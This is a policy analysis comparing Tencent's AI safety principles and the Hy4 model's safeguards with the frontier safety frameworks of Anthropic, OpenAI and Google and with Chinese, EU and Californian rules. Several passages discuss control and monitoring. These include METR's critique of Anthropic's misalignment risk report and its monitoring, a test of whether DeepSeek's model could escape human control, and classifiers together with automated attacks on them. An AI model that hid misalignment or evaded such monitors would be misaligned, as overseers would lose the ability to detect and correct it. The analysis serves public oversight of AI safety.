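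But defenders also use penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and reverse engineering, which shows analysts what a virus does, so the filter on Hy4's training data may make the model less useful to them. A model that programs well may also work out some attacks from its general knowledge of software. Tencent told Reuters that it wanted to limit the model's potential for attack. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Tencent removed the model's hacking abilities and kept its defensive ones. The filter supports what Tencent told Reuters, but confirming the stronger claim would require tests of the finished model.

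According to BigGo Finance, Tencent said that Hy4's biological abilities remain far below high-risk thresholds because the model cannot yet turn basic biological knowledge into a protocol that someone could carry out. It is sensible to focus on this ability, since reciting facts about a virus is much easier than guiding someone through the laboratory work. But BigGo Finance's account does not include the thresholds or identify who set them. Tencent's assurance also relies on a weakness that a later model may not have, or that a user might partly overcome by training Hy4 further or connecting it to specialised software.

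The evidence should be in the system card. Tencent (2026) promised in its launch announcement to publish weights and system cards "in the coming days". The card came out with the weights sixteen days after the launch, and 凤凰网 reported that it covers Tencent's methods for evaluating safety, the test results and the known risks. Neither 凤凰网 nor TechNode published any of the results. The most informative test for an open model like Hy4 would be to train it on the kind of material Tencent filtered out and measure how much of the ability comes back.

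At the launch, Tencent said that in its internal evaluations Hy4 had a hallucination rate of 7.2 percent, down from 12.95 percent in the preview, and that errors from unsupported assumptions had fallen from 23.1 to 5.6 percent. Those are large improvements, though 7.2 percent is still about one case in 14, and a business would want to know how hard the questions were.

In the same announcement, Tencent said Hy4 was "advancing into the next stage of Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps develop better AI. Hy4 had already optimised the systems Tencent uses to train smaller models. Tencent presented this as research progress, and its safeguards emphasised cybersecurity and biology. Self-improvement deserves separate attention because a developer that hands more of its research to a model has fewer chances to notice when something goes wrong.

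Shortly before the August preview of Hy4, Tong answered criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI. According to 爱范儿, he said that it was impossible not to feel some anxiety, that a serious shortage of computing power had held back training and products, and that Yao Shunyu and his team would achieve more with Hy4. These remarks were about the pace of Tencent's AI work. Reuters and BigGo Finance attribute the safeguards to Tencent as a company and do not mention Tong.

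### Yao Shunyu on biological risk and open models

Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, has been much more direct about severe risks than Tong. BigGo Finance reported in November 2026 that he had told a science symposium that AI's abilities in hacking and biology would reach "a threshold where they can actually cause harm". He expected AI to master biology soon, which would speed up drug development but also bring a risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. He said that all Chinese AI companies and all companies that release open models must take these dangers seriously. He added that biology may be more complex to manage than hacking.

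Tencent's assurance that Hy4 is "far below" the threshold describes one model at one time. If Yao is right, it will soon be out of date, and Tencent will need a rule for what to do when a model gets close. Yao's own plans may make that happen sooner. He wants to operate an "autonomous science lab" that can run complex experiments from beginning to end. If its work includes biology, the lab will need the ability to turn knowledge into protocols, which Tencent cited as missing from Hy4.

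Taiyo Fujii, a science-fiction author on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, was more sceptical in the same article. He compared warnings about AI to the prophecies of Nostradamus because they specify neither a time nor a cause. Yao did name a cause, but gave no date. Fujii thought it more dangerous for people to blur responsibility by saying that the AI did it. Ma had asked about a similar problem in 2018.

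Yao also disagreed with American companies such as Anthropic, which have argued that developers must keep the most advanced models closed to prevent serious harm. He said China's open approach can also help strengthen defences. This argument has some force for cybersecurity, because a hospital or small software company can run an open model on its own systems to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. It is weaker for biology. A software company can send out a repair in days, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and give to people, and the developer cannot take the model back in the meantime. Yao himself considers biology harder to manage, which is a reason not to treat the two alike. He also said that the gap between Chinese and American models is not large, so Tencent cannot rely for long on its models being less capable.

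### Outside pledges

A promise to other companies or governments could add some of what Tencent's own principles lack, such as a deadline or an outside judge. In early November 2026, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies helped draft a report for the World Internet Conference on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to BigGo Finance, the report contains a warning that AI's growing ability to design pathogens is "potentially creating major public health risks". Tencent has therefore contributed to a report that covers the problem Yao described, but this does not commit it to testing or withholding any model.

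Two earlier sets of promises would go further than Tencent's five principles: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance's AI Safety Commitments from December 2024. The principles mention neither set and include only a general commitment to contribute to standards and work with others. They are therefore not evidence that Tencent signed either set, which would need to be checked against the lists of signatories.

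## How Tencent's approach compares with Western safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written plan for its most capable models. It sets out in advance which dangerous abilities would call for which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks. Tencent has not published its "safety red lines", which may be part of such a plan.

### How the frameworks work

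The main Western safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This version of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Google updated its framework in April 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

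Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cover chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anthropic's policy lacks. Google adds nuclear and radiological weapons and, on an exploratory basis, AI that can manipulate people on a large scale. Anthropic and Google also address misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

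A capability threshold describes what a model would enable someone to do. Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open new ones.

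A model could reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected progress in AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

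Google tests a new frontier model before its first outside release. It tries to give the model the tools and computing power that users would give it, because an under-resourced test can make a dangerous model look safe. It also sets an alert below each critical level so that a model does not pass that level unnoticed between tests. Anthropic no longer commits to particular tests because it says it cannot yet tell which ones will be conclusive. It promises to publish its evidence and reasoning in a risk report every three to six months.

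Some safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. For these, Google recommends stronger security as the stakes rise, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The rest limit what users, or the model itself, can do. For a model at a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Each company judges for itself whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, then inform the board and a separate trust that helps govern the company. Approval from the board and the trust is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being risky too. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google assigns the decision to an "appropriate governance function"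 that it does not name.

These thresholds have had practical effects. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this made Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power.

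### Five questions for both sides

| Question | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms? | Catastrophic or severe harm from weapons, automated AI research and, depending on the company, cyberattacks, manipulation or misaligned AI | Privacy, data security, unfair algorithms and misuse; for Hy4, also hacking and biology |
| What triggers action? | A model nears or reaches a capability threshold | Tencent finds a risk, or a product meets a red line that is not public |
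| What must follow? | Stronger safeguards and a written case that the risk is acceptable | A quick response and better safeguards |
| Who checks? | Senior staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Nobody named in the principles; outside testers for Hy4 |
| What is public? | The framework and reports on new models; at Anthropic, also regular risk reports | The principles and the Hy4 system card |

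Tencent has come closest to Western practice in testing and publication. Its 81-page system card for Hy4 includes independent tests for frontier risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls this a first for a major Chinese AI company. However, the card covers only Hy4 and does not oblige Tencent to test its next model in the same way or to hold that model back if it fails.

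That obligation is the main thing a framework can add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that eight of the policies set conditions for halting development. Tencent is not among the twelve, and its five principles contain no rule for a model that crosses the "high-risk thresholds" Tencent used for Hy4.

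### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer's tests show that its next model can guide someone with a biology degree through making a known and dangerous virus.

At Anthropic, this model would reach the lower weapons threshold. The company promises protections at least as strong as its present ones: classifiers (models that screen questions and answers), exemptions only for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and controls against theft of the weights. A plan from October 2024, still on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), describes how the layers should work together. The company first decides how much access a user should have. Classifiers then check each exchange in real time, slower ones study the answers afterwards, and staff patch any weaknesses found. In October 2026 Anthropic reported building an automated system to attack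 its biological classifiers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system met the goal of matching or beating all of the company's paid outside testers combined.

Google would develop safeguards, test them, write a safety case and wait for its governance function to approve the release. OpenAI's framework would rate the model High, and OpenAI would need adequate safeguards working before release. If the model were rated Critical, OpenAI would also need them during development.

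The instructions are less definite if the safeguards are inadequate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy promised a pause in that case. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still says it would strongly consider a pause, but its remaining commitments to delay concern models that automate AI research, and apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are being equally careful. Google can count it in a model's favour that other companies' public models are just as capable and have weaker protections. This reasoning makes sense for each company separately, but if every company uses it, the worst-protected model on the market sets the standard for all of them.

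Tencent's principles would require it to respond quickly to the risk and to observe its red lines. An engineer could not tell from these principles alone whether to cancel the release, delay it or add a filter. This lack of guidance matters more at Tencent because it has published Hy4's weights, and people who download a model can run it without classifiers like Anthropic's. Tencent's strongest safeguard for the imaginary model would be to keep the weights private, but no published rule requires it to do so. Google's framework addresses open weights, but it lets Google accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

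### A bank that exposes its clients' data

Now suppose that a bank's customer-service assistant has shown 3,000 clients somebody else's account balance.

The Western frameworks give no instructions for this. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for harms on the scale of threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The omission is deliberate, and Anthropic says it addresses other risks elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. A bank that built its assistant on Claude would have to turn to its contract, its own security staff and data protection law.

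Tencent's documents are more helpful here. The five principles explicitly cover privacy and data security, and the access control that Dowson Tong recommended is meant to prevent this kind of leak. The records that Zhu Dianjun described for agents would help investigators identify the 3,000 affected clients. But nearly all of this is advice on how to build the system. A manager who discovers the leak would not learn from it whether to switch the assistant off, whom to tell or who should pay.

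Chinese law covers most of those questions. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, the bank must act immediately to limit the damage and notify the regulator and the clients. It need not notify the clients if it has effectively prevented any harm, unless the regulator requires it to. If clients sue, the bank has to prove that it was not at fault. For a serious violation, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. If Tencent handled the data for the bank, it would have its own duty to secure the data and help the bank comply. A bank in the European Union would normally have 72 hours to notify its regulator.

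### Binding rules in China, the EU and California

Tencent's voluntary principles are only part of what governs its AI in China. Since August 2023, interim measures have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use lawfully obtained training data, protect what users type in, handle complaints and act against discrimination. Companies must also keep illegal content out of their AI's answers, including content that the state considers a threat to its authority. If such content appears, they must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

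Some of the accompanying tests are more exact than anything in the Western frameworks. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee listed 31 kinds of risk for providers to test for. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90 percent should be acceptable. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and, to discourage overcaution, no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help someone make a virus.

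Chinese law also partly replaces the rights over automated decisions that Tencent included in ARCC but left out of its current principles. Under the 2021 law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

The interim measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. Western frameworks cover more of this internal development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with keeping models contained during research, and Google assesses risky internal uses as well as releases. China may close part of the gap. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke, and a government policy document from September 2026 adds loss of control to its list of risks.

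The EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. With its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI is trying to match its practice to both sets of rules. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and although California now requires them of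 large developers, the developers still choose most of the content.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. At that rate, Hy4, with 49 billion active parameters, would cross the European threshold after about 34 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 340 trillion, not counting any later training. The lower figure is plausible for a model of this size, and the higher one much less so. European duties would also depend on whether Tencent offers the model in the EU, which its licences for several earlier Hunyuan models excluded.

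### Whether the comparison is fair

Principles and procedures serve different purposes, so it proves little that five sentences from Tencent are vaguer than a 21-page policy from Anthropic. Google presents its framework as an addition to its own AI Principles. A fairer comparison would set Tencent's principles beside Google's, and Tencent's unpublished internal release procedures beside the Western frameworks. A Chinese company's filings with its regulator may also contain the equivalent of some of the evidence that a Western company publishes. Officials can act on those filings, but customers and outside researchers cannot check them.

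A published procedure may also be weak. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. METR reviewed that argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the overall risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

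The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. Even so, their criticism also applies to Tencent's assurance about Hy4 and biology, which relies on the same kind of limit.

Precise thresholds also leave room for disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research in July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, below the threshold of 2. On 10 November Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner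 found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, where people worried about runaway AI research would be more likely to see it than in a share prospectus.

Independent ratings could help compare Tencent with Western developers, but the best-known one, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, does not cover Tencent. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received a D or D−. Those grades should not be applied to Tencent, which has since published external tests of a kind new for a large Chinese developer.

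AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Kevin Xu, founder of the American technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital, who sees "more similarities than differences" between the two countries on AI safety issues. The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports Xu on the risks themselves. Yao Shunyu's warnings about biology would fit easily into a Western framework, and Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of whether its model could escape human control. The difference is clearer in what companies publish. In her discussion of Chinese developers, Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.
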